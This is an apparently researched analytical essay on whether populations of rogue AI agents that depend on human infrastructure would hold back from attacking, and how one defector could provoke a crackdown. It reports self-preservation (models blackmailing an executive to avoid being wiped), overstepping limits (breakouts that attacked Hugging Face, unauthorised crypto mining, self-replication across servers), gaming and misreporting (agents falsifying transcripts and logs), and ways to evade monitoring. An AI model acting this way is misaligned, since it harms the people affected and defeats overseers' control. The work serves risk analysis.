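# Defectors among rogue AI agents that depend on humans

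## Rogue AI agents and what they need from humans

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, browse the web, send messages and sometimes spend money. A rogue agent is one that keeps operating without any human or organisation controlling it. As of December 2026, nobody has documented one that lasted, though agents have broken out of test environments and researchers have watched models copy themselves from machine to machine in closed networks.

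An AI agent that escaped human control would still depend on people to operate power stations, data centres and networks, and to make chips. This dependence gives the agent a reason to leave humans alone, since humans who feel attacked may cut off what it needs. The reason would weaken as AI systems approached self-sufficiency, the point at which they could keep themselves running and growing without human work. Until then, dependence looks fairly reassuring, at least when there is only one such agent, but a world with one rogue agent could well have thousands, of different makes and with different goals. One reckless agent among them might provoke humans into acting against all the others.

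### Breaking out and staying out

Press coverage in 2026 used "rogue" loosely. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the activity into four types: breaking into a system, breaking out of containment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. When Sourbut wrote in October 2026, break-ins and breakouts had happened, but full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical. The best-known breakout came in July, when OpenAI agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, it was the only breakout among the incidents reported by August. In the other cases the models already had internet access, because an outside evaluator had left it on by mistake or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed it.

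After an agent escapes a sandbox, the sealed environment of a test, it may send traffic all over the internet while its model still runs on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can end the episode by stopping the job. To keep running after that, the agent needs a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on hardware that the developer does not run. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls this a rogue external deployment. A rogue internal deployment runs unsupervised on the developer's own machines.

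Rogue deployments inside AI companies are the nearer prospect. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Wiblin (2026), METR concluded that agents at all four could start small rogue deployments but could not keep them hidden from an investigation. METR's tester inside Anthropic expected a misbehaving model to be caught within days, or weeks at most.

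Some critics object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) treats it as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents did what their training rewarded, in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence.

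The critics seem to be right about motive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to beat a benchmark. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say they think the episode unfolded almost like a takeover attempt. But even they grant that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed to take over. In Wiblin's account of the METR study, the main motive for a rogue deployment in mid-2026 comes from ordinary assignments, because models work under compute limits and training rewards them for appearing to finish. One Claude model was told to use an account that had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead.

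Still, an agent can escape human control while persistently pursuing a task that a human set, and the definition depends on control. The critics' point does matter for what such an agent would mind losing.

### From one escape to a population

The idea of a whole population of rogue agents goes back to METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It made agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown a threat class of their own, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put it. The path runs roughly as follows:

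1. **Spread.** Copies of a model reach machines that its developer does not control.
2. **Income.** The copies bring in money, by honest work or by fraud.
3. **Compute.** They turn the money into processor time.
4. **Growth.** More processor time runs more copies, which bring in more money.
5. **Evasion.** All the while they stay ahead of anyone trying to shut them down, and METR doubted that authorities could close well-hidden clusters.

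In 2025, AI models could not do a good part of what replicating on their own requires. AISI's *RepliBench* split replication into obtaining the weights, copying them onto new machines, acquiring money or compute, and persisting there, and tested the component skills with 20 families of tasks. On 15 of them, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Every model failed an identity check like one a bank might use, which required a fake ID and a matching selfie. Models also struggled to set up lasting deployments.

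Later tests changed the findings most on whether agents can spread to new machines. Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, told a model to find a flaw in a web application, take over the server behind it and install a working language model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed this in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse; Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, managed it in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. None of these models can reach its own weights, so they copied an open-weight model (one that anybody can download). But a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy itself, in 33% of runs and on a single data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI). Starting from one prompt on a machine in Canada, it then spread from server to server through the United States, Finland and India in 2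 hours 41 minutes.

The targets were easy. Each had a single planted flaw and no defensive layers, and the prompt named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the experiment.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, addressed part of that bottleneck. They built a worm (malware that copies itself between computers) around an open-weight model and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines with common real-world weaknesses. Over 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It ran its model on the GPUs it captured, and machines too weak to run the model sent their queries to those GPUs, so they could still help the worm spread. Because humans designed and launched the worm, the experiment shows what such a worm can do but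 gives no evidence about whether an agent would try this unprompted.

By October, researchers were studying household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic in which a model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that only the larger GLM-5.2, among the open-weight models tested, completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought that a replicator on cheap devices might double in number every few days. At three days per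 doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody interfered and vulnerable devices did not run out.

Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected some "vendor exaggeration" in this. Running a small model on cheap television boxes is some way from a crisis, but the supply of such boxes is real. Cybernews notes that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices reported in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

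Earning income looks like the step in METR's chain that a rogue agent is most likely to fail. Air and colleagues put the rent of a suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy must earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. A worm that runs on hijacked GPUs avoids the problem because it pays no rent. In a small precedent for agents taking resources for themselves, researchers with links to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

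It is harder to predict whether rogue agents could evade detection. Air and colleagues point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. But the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian, as Futurism reported, that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network at every hop would be very noisy. Smaller models would be less noisy but also less capable, and METR found that even strong agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide, such as encoding suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more.

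### What humans would still supply

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described to Gulf News an agent that rents its own hardware, so its developer can no longer unplug it. Such an agent would still depend on whoever rents it the hardware, and on their electricity supplier. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the same article that the most capable models need huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host them.

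Air and colleagues write that a finished replica has no external dependencies. This is true of its software, which can run without calling any other server. But the replica still needs a working GPU and electricity, and it can do little in the world without a network connection.

Some of these losses would stop an agent immediately, while others would take years to matter. There is no rogue population to observe, so the times below are rough inferences from how each supply works.

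| What the agent needs | Who provides it | How soon its loss would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | At once, or when backup power runs out |
| Network access | Telecoms and internet companies | At once for an agent spread over many machines; a copy on one machine could go on computing, cut off from the world |
| Hosting | Cloud companies, or the owners of hijacked machines | Within hours of discovery, unless copies run elsewhere |
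| Money and payment | Customers, victims, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | When the next bill falls due; little effect on an agent that steals its compute |
| Replacement chips and repairs | Chip makers and technicians | Over years, as hardware fails |

Slow losses matter to an agent with long-term plans. Even if it could survive next week without chip factories, it could not survive the next few decades, so an attack that wrecked the factories would eventually destroy the agent too, even if nobody retaliated.

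Dependence on humans also varies a good deal between agents. A frontier-sized model in a rented data centre relies on a handful of companies, any one of which could shut it down there. A small model spread across television boxes relies on thousands of households that do not know it is there. Zhou and Freeman stress that such a replicator has no central point to shut off. Humans supply everything it uses, but they could cut it off only by switching off their own devices.

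### The case for restraint

Restraint means not attacking humans because the expected response would cost the agent more than the attack would gain. For one agent the reasoning fits in a single inequality. Let g be what the agent expects to gain from an attack, after allowing for the chance of failure and for any damage the attack itself does to the agent's supplies. Let q be the probability that the attack provokes a crackdown, meaning a human response that removes resources or freedom from agents. Let L be what this agent would then lose. The agent attacks only if

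g > qL.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent would lose everything it has in a crackdown, a loss we can value at 100. If stealing processor time worth 5 has a 50% chance of provoking a crackdown, the expected loss is 50, far more than the gain. If the chance is only 3%, the expected loss is 3 and the theft is worthwhile. Dependence on humans therefore gives the agent a much stronger reason to avoid conspicuous attacks than quiet ones.

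The inequality yields restraint only on certain premises, and they are not equally secure.

The agent has to want to continue, if only in the sense that its goals go better if it keeps running. An old theoretical argument for expecting this, which Air and colleagues repeat, is that an agent with a long task does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls. The evidence from current systems is weaker. Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication between 2023 and 2025, a period in which measured ability rose from 5% to 60%. An agent that cares only about finishing a task by Friday loses very little from a crackdown after that. A copy also may not value its own survival. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), committed advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents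 in the 2026 incidents took self-sacrificial action. If they are right, the threat of deletion may matter little to an individual copy, and L has to be measured by what happens to the copy's goals.

The agent also has to predict the response, and current models may be poor at this. METR's tester at Anthropic assembled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and Wiblin reports that the best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. Predicting how governments and companies would react to an attack is a different task, but it requires similar judgement. An agent is deterred by its own estimate of q, so one that puts q at 3% when it is actually 50% will attack when it should not.

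Lastly, the agent has to need humans and be unable to replace them yet. This premise looks the safest for now, but unlike the others, it will eventually stop holding. As AI systems approach self-sufficiency, L shrinks towards what humans could still destroy by force, and the same agent with the same goals may conclude that an attack is now worthwhile.

If all of this is right, a careful agent holds back, but a population of agents might not. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing a realistic worst case as a swarm of different models on different hardware, using a variety of ways to replicate. Each of those agents would have its own g, L and estimate of q, and g would have to be below qL for every one of them. The inequality also covers only the agent's own attack. If humans cannot tell the agents apart, or do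 not try to, an agent whose g is far below qL can hold back and still lose L because of what another agent did.

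## Why a larger and more varied population is likelier to contain a defector

An agent that attacks humans keeps whatever it gains, while all the agents that suffer in the resulting crackdown share the loss. Economists call such harm to others an externality. Because of it, an agent that reasons correctly and bears other agents no ill will can still become a defector, an agent that attacks or provokes humans even though most of the population would lose by it.

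Suppose there are 1,000 rogue agents, and one of them can gain 2 from an attack that has a 10% chance of provoking a crackdown in which every agent loses 10. In the condition for restraint, g = 2, q = 0.1 and L = 10. The attacker expects to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than its gain, so it attacks. The population as a whole expects to lose 1,000, which is 500 times the attacker's gain.

The attack benefits the attacker on average if the risk of a crackdown is below 20%, but it benefits the population as a whole only if the risk is below 0.02%. With 10,000 agents, the population's threshold falls to 0.002% while the attacker's stays at 20%. A larger population therefore has more to lose from an attack, but the attacker has just as much reason to launch it.

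Agents are less likely to defect if they care about each other. An agent that counted the losses of just two others as its own would expect to lose 3, so it wouldn't defect. Copies of one model working towards a single goal might well count each other's losses this way, but copies don't automatically share a goal. If each copy is instructed to make money for its own account, or wants its own process to keep running, copies with identical weights have about as much reason to exploit each other as unrelated agents do.

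### The chance of at least one defection

Let p be the chance that a given agent defects over some period, say a year. If N agents decide independently, the chance that none of them defects is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent independently has a 0.001 chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects that year is about 10% for 100 agents, 63% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 10,000. To keep the risk at 10% with 10,000 agents, each agent's chance of defecting would have to be about one in 95,000. The risk also grows with time, so 1,000 agents over ten years are as likely to produce a defector as 10,000 agents over one year.

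The formula also affects how to read the incidents of 2026. The AI researcher David Krueger, writing in Fortune (2026), described an agent that published a hit piece on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and another that kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop. Krueger counted three such incidents in three weeks and called them a pattern. These agents worked for people, so they were not rogue agents. If a million agents were in use, a one-in-a-million weekly chance per agent would produce an average of one incident a week. A steady run of incidents is therefore compatible with nearly all agents behaving well nearly all of the time, but even that low rate would be dangerous for a population that a single incident could ruin.

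So far every agent has had the same p. Suppose instead that 990 agents out of 1,000 each have a one-in-100,000 chance of defecting, and the other ten each have a one-in-ten chance. The 990 careful agents alone would produce a defection about 1% of the time. Adding the ten reckless ones raises that to 65%. The average p is still about 0.001, and 1,000 agents that all had p = 0.001 would produce a defection 63% of the time, so variety around a fixed average makes little difference to the total. But nearly all of the risk now comes from the ten reckless agents, and making the other 990 even more careful would barely reduce it. Variety also makes a low average harder to maintain, because a population with many makers and many uses has more ways to acquire a few very reckless members.

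Hendrycks (2023) gives reasons to expect such variation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He imagines businesses giving their agents different goals and limits, with a less responsible company replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the agent with the weaker limit to outperform the others and spread, because it has more options. Some developers might build safe agents, but others could still build selfish ones.

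If selection worked like this among rogue agents, p would change, though it is less obvious in which direction. An agent that spreads because it avoids getting caught is probably good at quiet theft, and humans would presumably shut down conspicuous attackers first. Selection could then produce a population that steals more and attacks less.

A large population looks much better if the outcome depends on its average member. *The polarity problem* compares one superintelligent system with many, where each has a 10% chance of being aligned, that is, of having goals compatible with human interests. A single system would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large number would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates, which seems better. This argument works when aligned systems can offset the others, but not when one bad agent is enough to trigger the harm. Even if 900 of 1,000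 rogue agents were certain to show restraint, the other 100 might not.

### When copies decide alike

Independence is a doubtful assumption for software, because two copies of one model in the same situation will tend to do the same thing. Suppose the population consists of k blocks of identical copies, and the copies in a block always decide alike. There are only k separate decisions, so the chance of at least one defection becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares independent agents with blocks of 100 copies, with p = 0.001 in both cases.

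| Agents | Chance of any defection if all are independent | Chance of any defection in blocks of 100 | Average number of defectors, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 10 |

The last column is the same for both arrangements, because copying makes defections rarer and larger without changing how many agents defect on average. When a block defects, 100 agents attack together. They can do more damage than one agent and may have a better chance of getting what they want, which would raise g. If the whole population were a single block, it would look perfectly restrained until all of its agents attacked at once.

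Since at least 2020, AI safety researchers have debated how alike the agents would be. The argument that they would be alike rests mostly on cost. Training a frontier model takes so much more computing power than running one that whoever trains it has enough to run a great many copies. Most organisations would find it cheaper to buy access to an existing model than to train their own. Those that did train their own would imitate whatever had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if AI systems help to build their successors, the successors may inherit their goals. On this view, advanced AI systems would mostly be safe or unsafe together, and unsafe ones could easily coordinate and wait for the best moment to act.

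According to the argument, by the time reckless latecomers can build such systems, the frontier will have advanced and theirs will be too weak to threaten humanity. This is less reassuring about crackdowns, because an agent far too weak to threaten humanity can still frighten people enough to provoke one.

Critics of the view that rogue agents will be alike accept that their algorithms will be similar, but point out that developers fine-tune models (train them further for a particular job) on very different data. If goals depend on fine-tuning, models with a common ancestor could have different goals. Defenders answer that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly directs it to a task without changing its deeper goals. Both sides also appeal to history. Fighter planes of the Second World War closely resembled each other, whichever country built them, because they competed at the same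 job, but vehicles in general vary widely. Likewise, rogue agents competing to rent the same cloud servers might be quite similar, but they would have less in common with small models spreading across television boxes.

Even identical copies of a model would not necessarily act together, because they would not all be in the same situation. One might have run out of money, another might have just received a threatening message, and a third might have spent a month talking to somebody who wants the power grid to fail. Suppose every copy would attack in some unusual situation, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of meeting that situation in a year. Among 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one meets it is 63%. The chance of an attack is the same as for 1,000 agents with independent dispositions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking that year.

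There seems to be little research on how consistently copies of one model behave across situations, but what exists suggests that details matter. In an account of audits that deliberately searched for failures, Anthropic cautions against taking the measured frequencies at face value, because the scenarios often contained details tailored to particular models. A model may have a low rate only because the auditors had not found the right version of the scenario for it. For the same reason, nobody can determine p for a rogue agent from a laboratory test.

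Some events would make copies that had diverged act alike again. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* discusses three ways in which many copies of a superintelligent AI might turn on humans at the same time. They might have been plotting all along. One copy, after thinking for longer than any test had allowed, might conclude that obeying humans does not serve its values, and pass that conclusion on to the others. Or a news event that all the copies hear about might put them in a new situation at once. In the last two cases, the AI would not have known beforehand that it would turn on humans, so testing could hardly have revealed it.

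Training could have a similar effect. Redwood Research suggests that teaching models to work well as subagents, which take orders from a managing agent, may also make them coordinate in ways that nobody approved. So k is probably not fixed for a given population. Thousands of copies may act independently in normal conditions but act as a few large blocks after a shock.

### Defection by mistake

An agent can provoke a crackdown even if it wants only what is best for the whole population. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on its own judgement, the group will take harmful steps too often, and more often the larger it is.

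In a simple example, five rogue agents each have the chance to sabotage a system humans use to track them. All five want what is good for rogue agents in general. Because of the likely response, the true value of sabotage to the population is −1, but no agent knows this. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. That requires an error greater than +1, which a given agent makes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five makes such an error is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With 20 agents, it is 97%.

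The most optimistic of these agents decides for everyone, even though none of them is biased and the average of their estimates would usually be a good guide. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

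If the five agents were copies that shared one error, the chance of sabotage would fall from 58% to 16%, but any sabotage would involve all five.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents could pool their information before anyone acts, take a vote, or let one agent decide. Without communicating, each agent could also ask what it should believe if it were the only one in favour. It would usually conclude that it had overestimated the benefits, so it should require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, where the agents initially think a step is equally likely to be good or bad, the best threshold for that estimate rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

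*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how much this kind of reasoning helps when each scientist in a group must decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and they consider wrongful publication and wrongful silence equally bad. If 15 scientists follow their impressions, somebody will publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. If each considers what the others' silence would imply about the paper, then one with a favourable impression should publish only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, the chance that a harmful paper appears drops to about 43%, and it settles near 42% however large the group becomes. However, a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would do far better, erring about 2% of the time.

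This helps a population of rogue agents only if the agents want the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues' advice is for those who act out of concern for the common good. The attacker in the externality example has made no mistake that the others could correct. It already knows that they oppose the attack because they would be harmed by it. It could take part in a vote, lose by 999 to 1 and attack anyway. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which five nations vote on a plan to cool the climate and one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. They consider whether the others should exclude that nation from the vote, but excluding it would not stop it from carrying out the plan.

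### Agents with other goals

Some agents would attack because harming humans is their goal. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes that once a recipe for a rogue AI is public, one or a few genocidal people could build one. An agent instructed to do as much damage as possible gains a lot from an attack and may place no value on continuing to run afterwards. Its dependence on humans limits what it can do but gives it little reason to hold back.

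How common such agents would be is anybody's guess. One explicit guess comes from Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*. It assumes a population of about 100,000 rogue AIs with these goals:

| Goal | Assumed share | Agents out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare for states | 20% | 20,000 |
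| Miscellaneous, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

These figures are assumptions made for a story, not data, and the story set this population in November 2026, when nothing like it existed. Still, they show that the exact share matters little. If 3% of agents were destructive, a random group of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The cyberwarfare agents also attack infrastructure and take risks that human operators would avoid, and counting them as defectors would raise the share to 23%.

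The scenario's reasons for the 3% are more useful than the number. In Ånestrand's scenario, some destructive agents come from malicious people, and others from curious people who tell an AI to end humanity to see what it will do. Others start out harmless but turn destructive after somebody talks them out of their safety training, or after they retrain themselves to remove a restriction and accidentally acquire harmful tendencies. The share stays small because humans hunt these agents first, but it never reaches zero because some always escape and agents from the other groups keep turning destructive. If that is right, removing every destructive agent once would not solve the problem for long.

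An agent may even want a crackdown if it competes with other AI systems for computing power or fears that a stronger system will soon displace it, because a scare could make humans shut its rivals down. It might provoke the scare itself or manipulate a less careful agent into doing so. For such an agent L is negative, so a higher chance of a crackdown makes the attack more attractive.

### Agents with little to lose

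Threatening to take away an agent's future does not deter it if it has no future to lose. An agent whose remaining prospects are worth 1 would attack for a gain of 2 even if a crackdown were certain to follow.

LawAI describes an Anthropic test in which a model working for a company learned from its emails that an executive planned to wipe it that afternoon and was having an affair. Models from five companies almost always blackmailed the executive. The test deliberately left them few other options and gave them obvious leverage, and newer models have since replaced them, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. It does show that the prospect of deletion can lead models trained separately by different companies to act with hostility.

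Forecasters' scenarios include the same motive. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the judgement that a highly capable, misaligned AI would plausibly resist being shut down. In Ånestrand's timeline, the most advanced AI breaks out after it learns that its developer plans to replace it with a safer one.

Rogue agents might be in this position more often than agents that work for a company. A copy that rents its hardware has to pay for it every day, and agents have so far done badly on tests of whether they can earn money. If many copies are a few days from losing their hardware, much of the population has little of its own to lose at any given time. The danger depends on what the copies value, because if other copies will carry on its goal, a copy still has a reason to protect them.

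Agents that need humans less also have less to lose from a crackdown. If a small agent on hijacked household devices expects to lose 1 and a large one on a rented server expects to lose 50, the small one will make attacks that the large one would never consider. Restraint would also fail at different times for different agents as they approached self-sufficiency. The population would lose the protection of shared restraint when the first agent stopped needing humans, possibly long before most of them could survive a crackdown.

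### Attacking too early

Other agents have plenty to lose but misjudge the risk. Suppose the true chance of a crackdown in the opening example is 50%, well above the 20% at which an attack stops being worthwhile. If one agent in 100 wrongly puts the chance below 20%, a population of 1,000 is almost certain to contain at least one that attacks.

A toy model from the AI safety debate applies the same idea to timing. A thousand hostile AIs are secretly preparing to defeat humanity. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance, but they don't know this, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Each attacks once it has prepared for as long as it thinks it needs. Most of the estimates are reasonable, but the AI with the lowest one attacks first, typically after a little under four years. The attack fails, and humans learn what the other 999 are planning.

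Agents that depend on humans could each be estimating how long it will take them to become self-sufficient. The first to attack would then be the agent that most underestimates how long it will need human-run power stations and chip factories.

Even a small population is likely to contain an AI that attacks early. With ten AIs instead of a thousand, the first attack typically comes after seven and a half years, still well short of ten years. With three, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them attacks early. If the thousand AIs were copies of ten models, and copies of the same model shared the same estimates, they would behave like ten AIs, except that about a hundred would attack on the same day.

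The model becomes less favourable to the plotters if AIs appear one after another. In one version, developers release new systems over five years. The early systems would need ten years to prepare and estimate this time badly, while the later ones need only one year and estimate it better. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system that attacks 7.6 years before it is ready, and the competent systems arrive too late to prevent it. Slower development can reverse this result. If the true preparation time falls from 100 years to one over half a century, and the errors are small, even the overconfident early systems wait long enough for capable successors to overtake them. But if the preparation time starts at 70 years instead of 100, the premature attack happens again.

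Attacking early can also make sense for a weak AI that expects stronger rivals. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1% now and grows by a fifth each year, while the number of rivals with incompatible goals doubles each year, and all of them are equally likely to win any contest that follows. After five years its chance against humanity is 2.5%, but it has 32 times as many competitors, so its overall chance has fallen from 1% to less than 0.1%. It does best by attacking at once, although it will almost certainly fail. If instead its chance against humanity doubled each year and the number of rivals grew by a fifth, its overall chance would rise to about 13%, so it would do better to wait. This example assumes that only one AI can win in the end, which need not be true of agents that mainly want to keep running.

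Some critics doubt that failed attacks will come first, because AIs may learn to judge their own strength before they are strong enough to win. Sailors planning a mutiny usually keep quiet until they have the numbers, so the captain isn't warned by a series of failed mutinies. This objection is fair for attempts to take over the world, since an AI has every reason to be careful about those, but it is weaker for smaller offences. People who would never attempt a coup commit fraud all the time, and some of them misjudge the risk and get caught. A rogue agent that empties a bank's accounts or shuts down a hospital for ransom only has to believe that it will get away with it, not that it can defeat humanity, and in a large population some agent probably will believe that.

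## How humans might respond to one agent's attack

When one agent attacks, the other agents suffer only if humans respond. To respond, humans have to notice the attack, attribute it to an AI, identify which one, persuade others to act, and then act effectively. An agent attacks only if g > qL, where g is its gain from attacking, q is the chance of a crackdown, and L is what an agent loses in one. Failures early in the sequence mostly lower q, while an ineffective crackdown lowers L.

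### From an attack to a crackdown

Suppose humans notice 80% of attacks, correctly blame an AI for 75% of those they notice, and agree to act in half of those cases. Then q, the chance of a crackdown, is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%. If the crackdown would destroy everything the attacker has, worth 100, its expected loss is 30. If the crackdown would destroy only a fifth of that, the expected loss is 6, so an attack worth 10 becomes worthwhile.

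People who notice an attack may still learn little about it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the agents falsified transcripts of the commands they had run and repeatedly tried to edit their logs, mostly without success. The outside investigators used an OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents already had a way to get the answers to their test and wanted to fool the program that they thought would check their work, but for weeks outsiders believed they were after the answers. In this case the owner of the machines was cooperating, and investigators of a rogue agent on hijacked hardware would probably have much less evidence.

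People might fail to identify the attacker even after a catastrophe. A reply to the 2022 essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* describes a scenario in which a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that it was an AI, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI did it. People might also blame rogue agents for an attack that humans carried out, and the agents could then face a crackdown even though none of them defected.

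Humans' failure to identify the attacker protects the other agents only if humans insist on punishing the attacker alone. In that case, they do nothing until they identify it, and q falls. If they are willing to act against every agent they can reach, they don't need to identify the attacker first.

Agreeing to act is harder without a plan. In April 2026, The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* noted that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the measures that came closest to addressing AI catastrophes, were designed for ongoing oversight and had no provisions for a crisis. Countries may also have to agree with one another, because an agent could copy itself across borders, as the model in Palisade's experiment did.

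Even a determined response might not reach the attacker. METR doubted in 2024 that authorities could shut down well-hidden clusters of rogue agents. Authorities might also aim at the wrong target. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do. For example, if an agent running on hijacked television boxes attacks and humans respond by tightening the rules for renting cloud servers, the attacker would lose little, while uninvolved agents that rent servers might lose everything.

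### Punishing the attacker or the whole group

A targeted response falls only on the agents responsible, while a collective sanction penalises a whole group for what one member did. Suppose an attack by one of 1,000 agents has a 50% chance of bringing a response that does 10 units of harm to each agent it hits. If the response always hits the attacker and only the attacker, the attacker expects to lose 5 units and the other 999 lose nothing. The others then gain nothing by stopping the attack, unless it would damage something they need. Under a collective sanction, each of them also expects to lose 5 units, so preventing the attack would be worth up to 5 units to each of them, if they could do it.

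However, a collective sanction punishes agents that hold back as well as those that attack. With a targeted response, an agent that holds back avoids an expected loss of 5 whatever the others do. With a collective sanction, it avoids that loss only if no other agent provokes the crackdown. If another agent does, an agent expects to lose 5 whether it holds back or joins in.

Humans might still choose a collective sanction because they're bad at finding culprits. If they respond half the time but find the right agent in one case out of five, an attacker expects to lose 1 from a targeted response, which is too little to deter an attack worth 2. A collective sanction would deter that attack if the attacker expected no other attack.

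Humans could compromise by punishing the attacker heavily and everyone else lightly. If the attacker lost 10 and every other agent lost 1, each bystander would have an expected loss of 0.5 to avoid, and an agent would still save 4.5 by holding back even when another agent attacked. But this works only if humans can identify the attacker, and if they could do that reliably, they would have less need to punish the agents collectively.

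In practice, humans would probably act against a whole category of agents, such as all copies of one model or all agents at one hosting company. Acting against all copies of a model is easier to justify if copies tend to decide alike, because an attack by one is then evidence about what the others would do in its position. Agents that share a hosting company may have nothing else in common.

Limits of this kind are also hard to communicate to the other side. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that enemies can sometimes limit the damage of a war by respecting obvious lines, such as a border or a ban on attacking cities. AI systems might have no territory, cities or civilians, so it is unclear which lines both sides would recognise. Goldstein is writing about AIs with roughly human-level power, which could fight something like a war, and the agents considered here could be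 much weaker. Still, if humans shut down 300 agents because they suspect one of them, the agents outside the 300 can't easily tell whether more shutdowns will follow.

### How distrust reaches newcomers

Humans who cannot tell agents apart have good reason to judge them as a group. The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, published as an article in 1996) gives the standard account. In its main example, corruption, people must decide whether to trust an official whose record they can see only in part, so they also consider how officials in general behave. They would ignore the group if they could see every record perfectly, but an official gains by keeping a clean record only if people can see at least some of it.

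The same reasoning applies to 1,000 rogue agents. Suppose 500 never attack, 100 attack whenever they can, and 400 attack only when it benefits them. Humans discover half of the agents that have attacked, and leave an agent alone only if they are at least 80% confident it is harmless.

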